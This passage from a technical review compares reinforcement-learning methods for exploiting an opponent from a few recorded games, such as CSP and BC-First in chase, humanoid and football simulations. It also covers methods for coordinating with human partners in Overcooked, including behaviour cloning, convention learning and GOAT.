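Another option is to make the adversary more realistic. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that earlier robust methods assume someone has already chosen a sensible range of conditions for the adversary to draw from. The paper aims to train an agent that does well in the real environment even if that range includes unrealistically hard conditions. In opponent modelling, Shen and How's ensemble term has a comparable effect, because it pulls the model towards the play of trained opponents in states that the recordings do not cover.

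### Later work

We found no direct successor to CSP from 2024 to 2026, though one may exist. Like CSP, it would use recordings of one fixed agent, the real simulator and an opponent model trained against the learner. Recent work on related problems usually lacks at least one of these.

The closest method is COffeE-PSRO, from *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. It looks for an equilibrium using only recordings, without a simulator and without targeting a particular opponent. The learner trains several models of the game's dynamics, measures uncertainty as the largest disagreement between their reward predictions, and subtracts a multiple of it from the reward. In some training games, the other player acts at random and the policy learns only to avoid uncertainty, so that it favours situations where the recordings give some evidence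 of what happens when an opponent deviates. In a bargaining game, the method tended to find solutions closer to equilibrium than other offline methods.

A penalty for uncertainty can rule out a move that a worst-case objective would choose. Suppose one model predicts that an unrecorded move will earn 5, the other predicts 9, and the best recorded move earns 4. An objective like CSP's would choose the unrecorded move because its worst case, 5, is still better than 4. A penalty of twice the difference between the predictions lowers the unrecorded move's average from 7 to −1, so the learner stays with the recorded one.

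In *Constrained Exploitability Descent*, Lu, Zhu and Zhao also look for an equilibrium from data alone, by keeping the learned policy close to the recorded one. In a single-agent problem, this constraint can push the learner away from the best policy. They find that it does less harm in adversarial games, where the best policy may be a random mixture of actions. Like COffeE-PSRO, their method produces a policy for use against any opponent, so the football team could not use it to learn how to exploit the weaknesses its rival showed in the ten games.

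## What the experiments found when the two methods were compared

After the maze, Wu and colleagues compared BC-First and CSP in three larger environments: a chase game, a contest between two simulated humanoids, and short football drills. In each, they trained the target agents by self-play and then froze them. When they used several targets, they trained each from a different random start and kept all of them rather than picking favourable ones.

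The response policies in BC-First and CSP used the same learning algorithm, settings and number of training steps. The clone in BC-First had the same network structure as the real target. Self-play works like CSP without the recordings. In the chase game, the researchers also trained an oracle directly against the real target, which shows roughly how much a learner with full access could earn.

### The chase game

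Three slow agents chase one fast agent around two obstacles. The chasers earn reward for hitting the runner, and the runner loses reward each time. The learner controlled the chasers in one set of tests and the runner in the other.

The experiments used three sets of recorded games. The target played against an opponent that moved at random in two sets, of 10 and 100 games, and against a well-trained opponent in the third, of 100 games. The table shows the average reward per game when the learner controlled the chasers.

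| Method | 10 games, random opponent | 100 games, random opponent | 100 games, trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 34.6 ± 1.6 | 33.6 ± 3.2 | 34.7 ± 4.1 |
| BC-First | 21.3 ± 0.8 | 25.2 ± 0.9 | 27.8 ± 1.9 |
| Imitation | 4.3 ± 0.3 | 4.1 ± 0.2 | 25.8 ± 0.7 |
| Self-play | 29.7 ± 2.8 | 29.7 ± 2.8 | 29.7 ± 2.8 |
| Oracle | 34.3 ± 6.2 | 34.3 ± 6.2 | 34.3 ± 6.2 |

Self-play and the oracle use no recordings, so their scores are the same in every column. CSP did about as well as the oracle with all three sets of recordings. No policy can beat a true best response, so the scores slightly above the oracle's 34.3 must come from noise or from an oracle that had not finished learning.

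BC-First, which clones the target and then trains against the clone, improved with better recordings. But with all three sets of recordings, it did worse than self-play, which ignores them.

When the learner controlled the runner, all the scores were negative, and those closer to zero are better.

| Method | 10 games, random opponent | 100 games, random opponent | 100 games, trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
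| CSP | −16.7 ± 0.4 | −17.5 ± 0.4 | −17.1 ± 0.1 |
| BC-First | −29.8 ± 4.0 | −21.8 ± 1.6 | −18.5 ± 0.4 |
| Imitation | −59.0 ± 0.6 | −54.2 ± 1.0 | −37.9 ± 1.4 |
| Self-play | −17.6 ± 1.5 | −17.6 ± 1.5 | −17.6 ± 1.5 |
| Oracle | −16.0 ± 0.3 | −16.0 ± 0.3 | −16.0 ± 0.3 |

With ten games, CSP did 13.1 better than BC-First, but self-play did 12.2 better without any data. More than 90% of CSP's advantage therefore came from avoiding the harm that BC-First caused. CSP could gain little beyond that, because even the oracle beat self-play by only 1.6. In the chaser role, again with ten games, CSP did 13.3 better than BC-First and self-play did 8.4 better. CSP therefore beat self-play by 4.9, which is better evidence that it found something to exploit.

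BC-First was much more sensitive to the recordings. As the runner, it gained 8.0 when the number of games rose from 10 to 100, and another 3.3 when a trained opponent replaced the random one. A trained opponent probably reaches positions more like those the response policy will later reach. Random play gave better recordings in Johanson and colleagues' poker experiments, but in a chase an aimless opponent may not lead the target through as wide a range of positions.

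CSP's scores barely changed from one set of recordings to another. Wu and colleagues see this as a strength, since the method works even with poor data, but it also leaves unclear how much the recordings contributed. As chasers, CSP had already reached the oracle's level with ten games and had no room to improve. As the runner, it had some room, but its scores were slightly worse with 100 games than with ten, and all three scores were within the error range of self-play.

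The imitation method copies the player that faced the target in the recordings, so it was bound to do badly when that player moved at random. It also did badly after copying a well-trained player from 100 games, scoring −37.9 as the runner, more than twice the loss of self-play. The clone's own mistakes may have led it into unfamiliar positions.

### Simulated humanoids

The second environment was You Shall Not Pass, which Bui and colleagues also used in their attacks. One humanoid tries to run past another and reach a line. The learner controlled the runner, and the targets were four blockers. For each blocker, the learner had five recorded games and 40 million steps of training in the simulator. The table shows the percentage of games that the runner won.

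| Target | CSP | BC-First | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 ± 6 | 65 ± 13 | 54 ± 20 |
| 2 | 65 ± 4 | 46 ± 14 | 59 ± 14 |
| 3 | 85 ± 8 | 71 ± 17 | 52 ± 2 |
| 4 | 88 ± 2 | 72 ± 7 | 60 ± 19 |

CSP won most often against every target. BC-First won more often than self-play against three of the four targets, so five recordings were useful here even with an ordinary frozen clone. Against the second target, however, BC-First won 46% of its games and self-play won 59%. The methods ranked in the same order against each target by average reward, which also includes credit for moving well.

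Wu and colleagues illustrate one of CSP's successes with images from the games. In the recordings, the runner detours along the upper side of the field, and the blocker moves up to stop it. During CSP's training, the opponent model continued to defend the upper side but also learned to defend the lower side, which the runner never used in the recordings. The response policy still learned to favour the lower side. Because the real blocker defended only the upper side, the runner consistently beat it.

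Here the response policy left the recorded states and did well, because it had trained there against a better defender than the real one. However, a clone trained only on games in which the blocker moved up might also have left the lower side open, and BC-First would then have found the same route. The example shows how CSP can succeed, but it does not explain why CSP won more often than BC-First.

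### Football drills

The football experiments used Google Research Football, a simulator with short practice scenarios as well as full matches. Wu and colleagues chose three scenarios: three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, a run-pass-and-shoot drill, and an easy counterattack. The learner defended in all three and also attacked in the first, making four tests. The attacking side wins if it scores, and otherwise the defending side wins.

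Each test had five targets, with five recorded games of each. The targets had different habits, such as preferring to attack from the left or from the right. Training lasted 25 million steps. The table shows win rates as percentages, and the averages in the last column give each target equal weight.

| Test | Method | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Target 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
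| Three against one, defending | CSP | 90 | 60 | 45 | 32 | 76 | 61 |
| | BC-First | 64 | 46 | 20 | 16 | 56 | 40 |
| | Self-play | 29 | 34 | 26 | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| Three against one, attacking | CSP | 81 | 88 | 83 | 84 | 78 | 83 |
| | BC-First | 83 | 74 | 68 | 79 | 71 | 75 |
| | Self-play | 75 | 76 | 73 | 70 | 74 | 74 |
| Run, pass and shoot, defending | CSP | 51 | 71 | 56 | 38 | 79 | 59 |
| | BC-First | 51 | 41 | 34 | 38 | 71 | 47 |
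| | Self-play | 57 | 36 | 25 | 37 | 76 | 46 |
| Counterattack, defending | CSP | 93 | 88 | 81 | 81 | 75 | 84 |
| | BC-First | 70 | 52 | 53 | 69 | 50 | 59 |
| | Self-play | 55 | 41 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 43 |

CSP beat BC-First against 17 of the 20 targets, tied against two and lost narrowly against one, but many of these results are uncertain. CSP's 51% against the first target in the run-pass-and-shoot drill has an error of ±33 points, and the error ranges of the two methods overlap for 12 of the 20 targets. The paper does not define these ranges or give the number of training runs behind them.

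The pattern across targets is more convincing than any single result. If the two methods were equally good and the untied comparisons were independent, CSP would win at least 17 of the 18 only about once in 14,000 attempts. Its advantage in these drills is therefore probably not due to luck, although a flaw in the set-up that affected all the comparisons could still explain it.

In football, BC-First had a higher average than self-play in all four tests, by only about one point in two of them but by 16 points in the counterattack. It did better than self-play against 13 of the 20 targets. Wu and colleagues remark that it did even worse than self-play, but that is true only for the other seven. Cloning was therefore worth doing in football, as it was with the humanoids, though CSP was a better way to use the same recordings.

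The harm in the chase game may be partly because self-play was already strong there. When it controlled the runner, its average was close to the oracle's, so a mistaken opponent model could only make things worse. In the football drill with three attackers against one defender, self-play stopped the attackers in only 30% of games, which left plenty of room for even a rough model to help.

### The gap between training and testing

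Wu and colleagues also measured how well training results predicted real ones. For each football test, they compared the win rate against the real target with the win rate against the opponent model used in training. On average, BC-First's win rate was lower against the real target than against the model, while CSP's was higher.

In the test where the learner attacked, BC-First soon won more often against its practice opponent than CSP did against its own, but less often against the real target. CSP improved against both its practice opponent and the real target. Its win rate in practice games was lower because the opponent in those games kept learning to fix its weaknesses, while BC-First's opponent was a frozen clone that could not.

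Practice win rates are a poor way to choose between the two methods, because each method practises against a different opponent. A football team that trained one policy with each method would probably see the BC-First policy win more practice matches and might choose it for that reason.

The gap also does not show which policy is better. A policy that wins 90% of its practice games and 80% of its real ones has a gap of −10 points, but it is much better than one that wins 30% and then 40%, which has a gap of +10 points. CSP can produce a positive gap by training against a model stronger than the target. The test win rates are the evidence that CSP's policies are better, and the gap helps to explain why practice was misleading for BC-First.

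In theory, if CSP finds the worst opponent consistent with the recordings, the gap cannot be negative for any target. The positive average fits that prediction, but the average can be positive even if the gap is negative for some targets, so it does not confirm that training found the worst opponent each time.

### Against the restricted Nash response

The restricted Nash response, a natural alternative to CSP, prepares for an opponent that follows the clone only with probability $p$. Wu and colleagues tested it in the chase game with $p$ at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They report that CSP scored higher for every value of $p$ and every set of recordings, in both roles, but they show these results in a chart without exact scores.

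They treat $p = 0$ as self-play and $p = 1$ as BC-First, so the tables above already show both ends of the range. When the learner controlled the runner and had 100 games against a random opponent, CSP scored −17.5, a negligible lead over the −17.6 of self-play, the most cautious setting. When the learner controlled the chasers, CSP led by between 3.9 and 5.0.

Wu and colleagues attribute this result to the restricted response ignoring possible errors in the clone. It relies on the clone equally in every state, which Johanson and Bowling had already found to be a problem with small amounts of data. The chase game was also an unfavourable test, because BC-First did worse than self-play there with every set of recordings, so putting more weight on the clone was risky. The clone was more useful in the humanoid contest and the football drills, where an intermediate $p$ might have done better,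 but Wu and colleagues did not report that comparison.

Wu and colleagues also don't make clear how they implemented the method. They describe the opponent as playing an equilibrium policy whenever it does not follow the model. In the original method, that part of the opponent instead learns to do as much damage as possible to the response. The difference matters because a fixed equilibrium policy may not punish a reckless response. But they equate $p = 0$ with self-play, so they probably did let the opponent learn.

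The right value of $p$ also depends on the opponent. Li and Huang found that, against a poker opponent with many small errors, a restricted response with $p = 0.5$ kept 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability. This trade-off varied a lot between opponents, so a method that chose $p$ for each target might have been a stronger baseline than four fixed values, although $p$ would be hard to choose well from only a few recordings.

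The comparison omits two methods more closely related to CSP. One is the data-biased response, which relies less on the clone where it has few observations. *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (2018) describes the other, also a poker method, which plans against an opponent whose strategy is constrained to agree with the observed games. Because the opponent's cards are often hidden, the constraints specify only how often it reaches each point in the betting, over all its hands, and how often it reaches a showdown. Both methods were designed for games that a computer can solve or nearly solve, so using them in the chase game would have required new approximations. We therefore know only that CSP beat one older cautious method in one environment.

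### Other explanations for CSP's results

The way Wu and colleagues made their targets may have favoured CSP. In states the recordings don't cover, CSP's opponent model behaves like a player trained to beat the learner. The real targets came from self-play, so they too were trained to beat capable opponents. The model's behaviour in those states may therefore have matched the targets more closely than it would match a person or a program with hand-written rules. None of the experiments used either as a target.

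The cloning penalty may also help in a way that depends little on the particular target. Self-play can cycle or settle on a strategy that works only against its own training partner, and recordings of any competent player might make training more stable. This would explain why CSP did so much better than self-play in football and why the set of recordings made so little difference in the chase game. Training CSP on recordings of the wrong target would test this explanation. If a policy trained on the first football target's games did just as well against the second, the policy would not be learning much about either target from the recordings. Each football test had five targets, so Wu and colleagues had what they needed for this experiment, but they do not report it.

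For the humanoids and football, they tried recording the targets against a random player, against the simulator's built-in player and against the target itself. The choice of opponent made no significant difference to the results. With only five games, perhaps none of the three sets of recordings covered enough states to give better results than the others. But if the recordings were the main source of CSP's advantage, we might expect the choice of opponent to matter.

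The comparison with BC-First also has problems. The researchers trained each clone until its loss stopped improving, so that an unfinished clone would not weaken BC-First's results. With five recordings, though, a network can keep improving its training loss by memorising individual actions. The researchers don't mention using held-out games to decide when to stop training, which might have produced a better clone. They also don't explain how they chose the strength of CSP's cloning penalty. If they tuned it against the real targets, CSP had help that the football team would not have before its match.

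The humanoid and football experiments had no oracle, so we don't know how much of the possible gain CSP achieved in them. An 84% success rate against counterattacks could be close to the maximum or well below it. The football scenarios are also much shorter than a match, so five recordings covered a larger share of what could happen than five recordings of full matches would.

### Later comparisons

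No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments between 2024 and October 2026, or tested CSP directly against a newer method. The main evidence that CSP does better than BC-First therefore still comes from CSP's inventors.

Research on related problems does not fill this gap. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) develops safe counter-strategies for games too large to solve, but it assumes that a model of the opponent is already available, so it doesn't test what happens when the model comes from a handful of games. Lu and colleagues' method did better than both behaviour cloning and an offline form of self-play in a combat game between two teams of robots. This independently supports constraining a policy by the data instead of simply copying the data. But they trained without a simulator and aimed for equilibrium play, so the result does not show whether CSP is the best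 way to exploit a particular opponent.

*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self Play* provides the closest independent evidence for combining self-play with a cloning loss. In its coordination games, agents could learn from a small amount of data which of several conventions a group was already using. However, the other players were partners, and training did not include an adversary that looked for the worst behaviour consistent with the data.

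## When the other agent is a partner

If two agents share a reward, a mistake by either one hurts both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this by comparing a small competitive game with a small cooperative one. In both, a program moves first and assumes that a person will reply perfectly. In the competitive game, the program chooses the branch where it expects 3, but gets 7 because the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it chooses the branch where it expects 8, and the person's mistake leaves both with 1, the worst possible result.

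Self-play is a weaker fallback with partners than with rivals. Equilibrium play guarantees a minimum payoff in a zero-sum game, but not when the reward is shared, because the partner may have settled on a different equilibrium.

### Cloning people in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks on a small grid put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving counter, which earns both of them 20 points. The researchers built five kitchen layouts, each with a different challenge. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily collide. In Forced Coordination, neither can deliver a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit, it helps to pass onions across a counter rather than carry them around it.

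The researchers recorded pairs of workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, playing together. They discarded games that ended early or scored below roughly what one person could score alone, which left 12 to 17 games per layout, each about 1,200 steps long. They split these randomly in half and fitted a clone to each half. The agent would train with the first clone, and the second would stand in for a human partner during testing. Each clone therefore learned from only six to nine games, though each game recorded two people's play.

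With so little data, the researchers described the kitchen to the clones using 64 hand-chosen features instead of its raw state. These features, such as the direction and distance to the nearest onion, dish and empty pot, let the clones treat similar situations alike. The clones still got stuck. Two of them might walk into each other over and over, repeating the same actions because nothing around them had changed. The researchers therefore added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same position. With this rule, most clones paired with themselves scored about as well as an average person in three of the layouts, but they did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

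The researchers next trained an agent as in BC-First, but with the clone as a partner instead of an opponent. An agent that trained with a competent clone from the beginning often learned to stand back and let the clone earn the points, so in every layout except Forced Coordination, they started with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the clone.

In simulation, self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the second clone. The agent trained with the first clone did better with the second, though not as well as one trained directly with it. This was a fairly easy test, because both clones came from the same kind of games. Even so, a planner that searched ahead using the first clone's predictions often got stuck in a loop with the second clone until the end of the game, partly because the researchers had removed all randomness from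 both clones to make the search computationally feasible.

### How the agents did with real people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with one type of agent. They compared the agent trained with the clone to a self-play agent and an agent trained in a small population of other agents. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than both in three layouts and about the same as the better of the two in the others. Over all the layouts, its advantage over the self-play agent was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

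That result depends on the researchers' decision to exclude 41 games. Some were incomplete, and in others people stood idle or deliberately got in the agent's way, apparently to see what would break it. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

The advantage was also smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent keeps taking one route to the serving counter even when someone is standing in the way. People learn to keep clear, which a clone never does. Because the clone is fixed, the agent trained with it also never learns to make use of a partner who adapts.

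A clone also acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent trained with it sees a wider range of states. The benefit might come mostly from that variety rather than from the clone's resemblance to people. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because training in a population should also provide variety and did not help. But their population had only three agents, so that result is weak evidence against the explanation.

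Later work collected more games per layout. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) fitted its clones with the same code and had 28 to 31 joint games for each. But pooling more people in one clone can mix their habits. If half pass onions over the counter and half carry them round, the clone may switch between the two from one moment to the next, which no real person does.

### Starting the clone from competent play

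Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) argue in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that training with a human clone rewards the agent for exploring states that two people working together would not reach, because the agent can exploit the clone's errors there. This is the same kind of problem as the false weakness in the maze, but with a partner instead of an opponent.

Yang and colleagues based their remedy on the assumption that people act more like experts than like someone pressing buttons at random. A neural network usually starts with random weights, so before training it predicts nearly random behaviour, and it has to learn from the recordings both how to cook and how people differ from a perfect cook. Yang and colleagues instead trained an agent by self-play across a huge range of kitchens, used its weights to initialise the clone, and then fitted the clone to the human games. A clone made this way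 should at least be able to make soup in states the recordings don't cover.

The test used a simulated person, a program with some settings fitted to human data. It played one game with a copy of itself in each of 40 kitchens, and the clones trained on half of these games. An ordinary clone delivered no soup in any of the five test kitchens. An agent trained with that clone did worse with the simulated person than one trained by plain self-play. The agents trained with the improved clones scored highest in almost all the test kitchens, though sometimes only narrowly.

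Yet the two kinds of clone had nearly the same loss on held-out games. The simulated person, like real people, waits in about 55% of steps because the game runs fast, and the ordinary clone kept its loss low mainly by giving too much probability to waiting. Held-out loss therefore didn't show which clone could do the task. A quick additional check is to have the clone play whole games and compare its score with the human score, although Yang and colleagues warn that a clone could match that score by memorising the recordings.

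Their experiments involved no real people. The clone also starts with the self-play agent's habits, because it starts from that agent's weights. If that agent always passes onions over the counter, the clone may do the same in states the recordings don't cover, even if the recorded people would carry the onions around the counter.

### A few observations can select a convention

Sometimes the learner can work out how to play without any recordings, and needs them only to find out which of several good ways of playing its partners have chosen. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self Play*, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich treat a convention as one equilibrium among several. They assume that the group the learner will join already follows one of them. All the players train together in simulation, and player $i$ maximises

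$$J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) + \lambda \sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

where $J_i$ is its own average return and $D_i$ is the small set of recorded actions for its role. Unlike CSP's opponent model, every player here tries to do well, and the cloning term pulls them all towards the recorded convention.

A small sample can be enough to identify a partner's convention. Suppose drivers keep either left or right, and that in some position a driver moves left with probability 0.9 under the first convention and 0.3 under the second. Each leftward move multiplies the odds in favour of the first convention by 3, so four such moves multiply them by 81. Four observations are useless for cloning because they don't show what to do at a junction with a car coming, but self-play can supply that behaviour.

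In the traffic experiment, ten agents drove around a grid. Each earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, self-play sometimes settled on driving on the left and sometimes on the right, and an agent that had learned one convention did badly among nine that had learned the other. With 20 recorded actions, two for each agent, the combined method learned the group's convention and came close to the reward of agents that had trained together. Cloning alone could not produce a good driver from the same 20 actions.

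A second experiment shows when cloning is enough. A speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, which has to move there. If each landmark has its own symbol, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes. Cloning worked for the speaker, which only has to learn one symbol per landmark. Cloning failed badly for the listener, which also has to navigate from wherever it is, but the combined method needed relatively few observations.

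Training with recordings can reach an equilibrium that self-play doesn't find. In a grid version of the Stag Hunt, two players earn 5 each if they step on a stag together, and a player earns 1 for picking a plant. A player who steps on a stag alone earns nothing. Early in training neither player can rely on the other, so ordinary self-play always led them to pick plants. Training with a moderate number of observations of a partner who hunts often led them to hunt.

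Holding players rigidly to the data can create false conventions, however. Suppose five players each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who makes the same choice. Everyone choosing A is an equilibrium, as is everyone choosing B. If the data force one player to choose A, the other four can settle on B, since each of them earns 3 and would earn only 1 by switching. The real group would not play this way, because the player choosing A would do better by switching to B. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest reducing $\lambda$ to zero during training to rule this out, although keeping it fixed caused no problems in their experiments.

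The method's main assumption is that the partners are in equilibrium. This is more plausible for which side of the road people drive on than for how quickly they fetch a plate in Overcooked. Carroll and colleagues did not use the method for Overcooked because people make mistakes that no equilibrium includes.

### Why the worst partner is the wrong one to prepare for

CSP prepares the learner for the most damaging behaviour that fits the recordings. This is pessimistic but sensible against a rival, who wants the learner to lose. A partner who shares the learner's reward has no reason to behave this way, and a partner model trained to do so will work against the learner as soon as play leaves the recorded states. It might block a corridor or hold on to the only dish.

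Suppose the recorded routine in a kitchen earns 60 points, and a new routine would earn 100 if the partner joins in and nothing if the partner refuses. A learner that considers only the worst case will keep to the old routine, even if it has good reason to think the partner would join in 95% of the time, so that the new routine would average 95 points. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can deliver alone, so any plan that leaves the recorded states earns no more points in the worst case unless it returns to them.

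Wu and colleagues acknowledge that staying within the data could be a trivial and near-optimal solution to most cooperative problems, and they tested their method only on competitive ones. CSP was useful in the maze because the learner could deviate from the data without risk. In a cooperative task, such deviations are risk-free only if the learner can complete the whole task itself, whatever its partner does.

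Real partners occasionally commit sabotage, as some of Carroll and colleagues' participants did. But an agent that prepared for sabotage at every step would lose most of what it could achieve with other partners.

### Handshakes

The same difficulty arises when researchers try to generate varied training partners. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes one approach, which trains each new partner to score well with a copy of itself and badly with the partners already in the collection. Researchers hope that each partner will then learn a different way to cook.

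The partner can satisfy both aims more easily by learning a handshake, such as turning left twice at the start of a game. If the other cook does the same, it must be a copy, and the two cooperate. Otherwise, the partner sabotages the game. Its scores make it look very different from the rest of the collection, but it may cook in exactly the same way, and it teaches the learner nothing about working with people.

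An earlier method, CoMeDi, tries to prevent this by starting some games from positions reached when a partner plays with a copy of itself and others from positions reached with a different partner. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that CoMeDi still produces rigid policies, because rewarding low scores with other partners encourages uncooperative behaviour.

### GOAT: an adversary that can only choose among cooperative partners

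Chaudhary and colleagues propose an alternative, Generative Online Adversarial Training (GOAT), in which one network generates partners and stays fixed during adversarial training. A separate adversary can only choose which of those partners the learner plays with.

The researchers first trained a population of simulated cooks with an existing method that encourages variety. They paired these cooks up and recorded 100,000 joint games. A variational autoencoder then learned to reproduce the games. Its encoder compresses a game $\tau$ into a vector $z$ of 16 numbers that describes how the cook played, and its decoder predicts each action from $z$ and what has happened so far. Training maximises

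$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t})\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

where $q(z \mid \tau)$ is the encoder's distribution over vectors. The first term is ordinary behaviour cloning with $z$ as an extra input. The second keeps the vectors close to a standard normal distribution, so that a new vector drawn from that distribution should also produce a reasonable cook. One decoder can therefore imitate many styles without blending them, which a single pooled clone cannot do.

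Adversarial training then repeats these steps:

1. The adversary, a small network, takes a random vector and turns it into another vector $z$.
2. The frozen decoder uses $z$ to act as a partner, $\mu_z$, for a whole game.
3. The partner plays one game with a copy of itself and one with the learner's policy $\pi$.
4. The algorithm computes the regret, $J(\mu_z,\mu_z) - J(\pi,\mu_z)$, which is the partner's score with itself minus its score with the learner.
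5. The adversary updates its choice of vectors to raise the regret, and the learner updates its policy to lower it. The partner's score with itself does not depend on the learner, so the learner can lower the regret only by cooperating better.

The following table uses invented scores to show which partners the adversary would prefer.

| Partner | Score with itself | Score with the learner | Regret |
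|---|---|---|---|
| Good cook with a familiar routine | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Good cook with an unfamiliar routine | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Cook who stands in a corner | 0 | 60 | −60 |
| Cook who sabotages anyone without the handshake | 200 | 0 | 200 |

An adversary that only tried to lower the learner's score would prefer the cook in the corner to either of the good ones. An adversary that maximizes regret would instead prefer the good cook whose routine the learner hasn't mastered, because the learner has the most to gain with that cook. But the saboteur has even higher regret, so maximizing regret doesn't prevent handshakes. GOAT depends on the frozen decoder being unable to produce them, which Chaudhary and colleagues expect because the decoder learned only from cooperative games.

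Another version used the same decoder but an adversary that simply minimised the score. This adversary kept returning to one kind of unproductive partner, including a cook who stood still in a corner, and the resulting agent did worse with a clone of human play. So the decoder can produce useless partners, even if it does not produce saboteurs. When the objective was regret, the adversary moved from one region of vectors to another during training, presumably as the learner mastered each style.

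Choosing partners by regret can also exclude useful ones. A cook who only carries dishes, for example, would never make a soup with a copy of itself, so its score with itself is zero and its regret can't be positive. The adversary therefore has no reason to choose this cook for practice, even though a learner that handled the onions might do very well with it.

### GOAT with human partners

Chaudhary and colleagues recruited 40 people through Prolific, an online platform for study participants. Each person played one round with each of six agents, in random order. The study used Counter Circuit and Multi-Strategy Counter, a harder layout where the cooks can make soup from onions or tomatoes and have to agree on which. One of the other agents had trained with a human clone, as in Carroll and colleagues' study, and four had trained with simulated partners.

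GOAT scored significantly higher than the agent trained with a human clone in both layouts. In Multi-Strategy Counter, it also beat all the others, scoring 38% higher than GAMMA, the previous best method. GAMMA picks partners at random from the same kind of generator, so this comparison comes closest to measuring what the adversary adds. In Counter Circuit, GOAT's score did not differ significantly from those of GAMMA or the agent trained with the population of simulated cooks. Chaudhary and colleagues think all three were close to the best possible score.

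The published p-values warrant caution. They are about 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻²⁰ for the comparisons with the clone-trained agent, and about 10⁻¹⁸⁰ for one of the other comparisons. With at most 40 scores per agent, an ordinary t-test could give 10⁻¹⁸⁰ only if the averages differed by hundreds of standard deviations. The tests may have treated many measurements from the same game as independent. The average scores appear only in a chart, but a 38% difference is large enough to matter if another study replicates it.

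An agent whose partner generator used no human data beat one trained with a human clone. The clone is a single fixed partner fitted to a few games, while the generator produces a range of competent partners. For an agent that has to work with any stranger, training with varied partners may help more than training with one that resembles the average person.

The generator's coverage is also limited. It learned from simulated cooks, so the adversary can't choose a style that none of them resembles. If those cooks rarely hesitate, for instance, the learner may get little practice with people who spend half their time waiting. Chaudhary and colleagues add that the generator needs enough data to learn a range of styles without memorising a few examples, so ten recordings would be too few.

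Ten recordings of a particular partner might still be useful. The learner could run them through the encoder and restrict the adversary to vectors near the resulting ones. The learner would then practise with cooks who resemble the real partner and remain cooperative in states the recordings don't show. This would be a cooperative counterpart to CSP, but Chaudhary and colleagues did not try it.

### Human studies in 2026

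For *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 participants played 60-second games of Overcooked with trained agents across five layouts. Agents that had trained with varied and deliberately imperfect partners coordinated well with the participants, and the result was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Scores were generally lower with people than with other programs, which the researchers attribute to differences in how well the participants knew the game. The researchers also counted collisions per delivery, which is useful because a team can score well even when one partner keeps getting in the other's way.

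In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 participants each played with six kinds of agent in one of two layouts and rated whether each agent adapted to them, got in their way or frustrated them. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) extends its human study to teams of three, in layouts where nobody can do well alone.

The agents in these studies, like GOAT's, are meant to work with any stranger, so they have no recordings of the participants to learn from beforehand. A test of the problem in this report would record each person for a few games, train one agent on that person's recordings and another on someone else's, and compare how well the person works with each agent.
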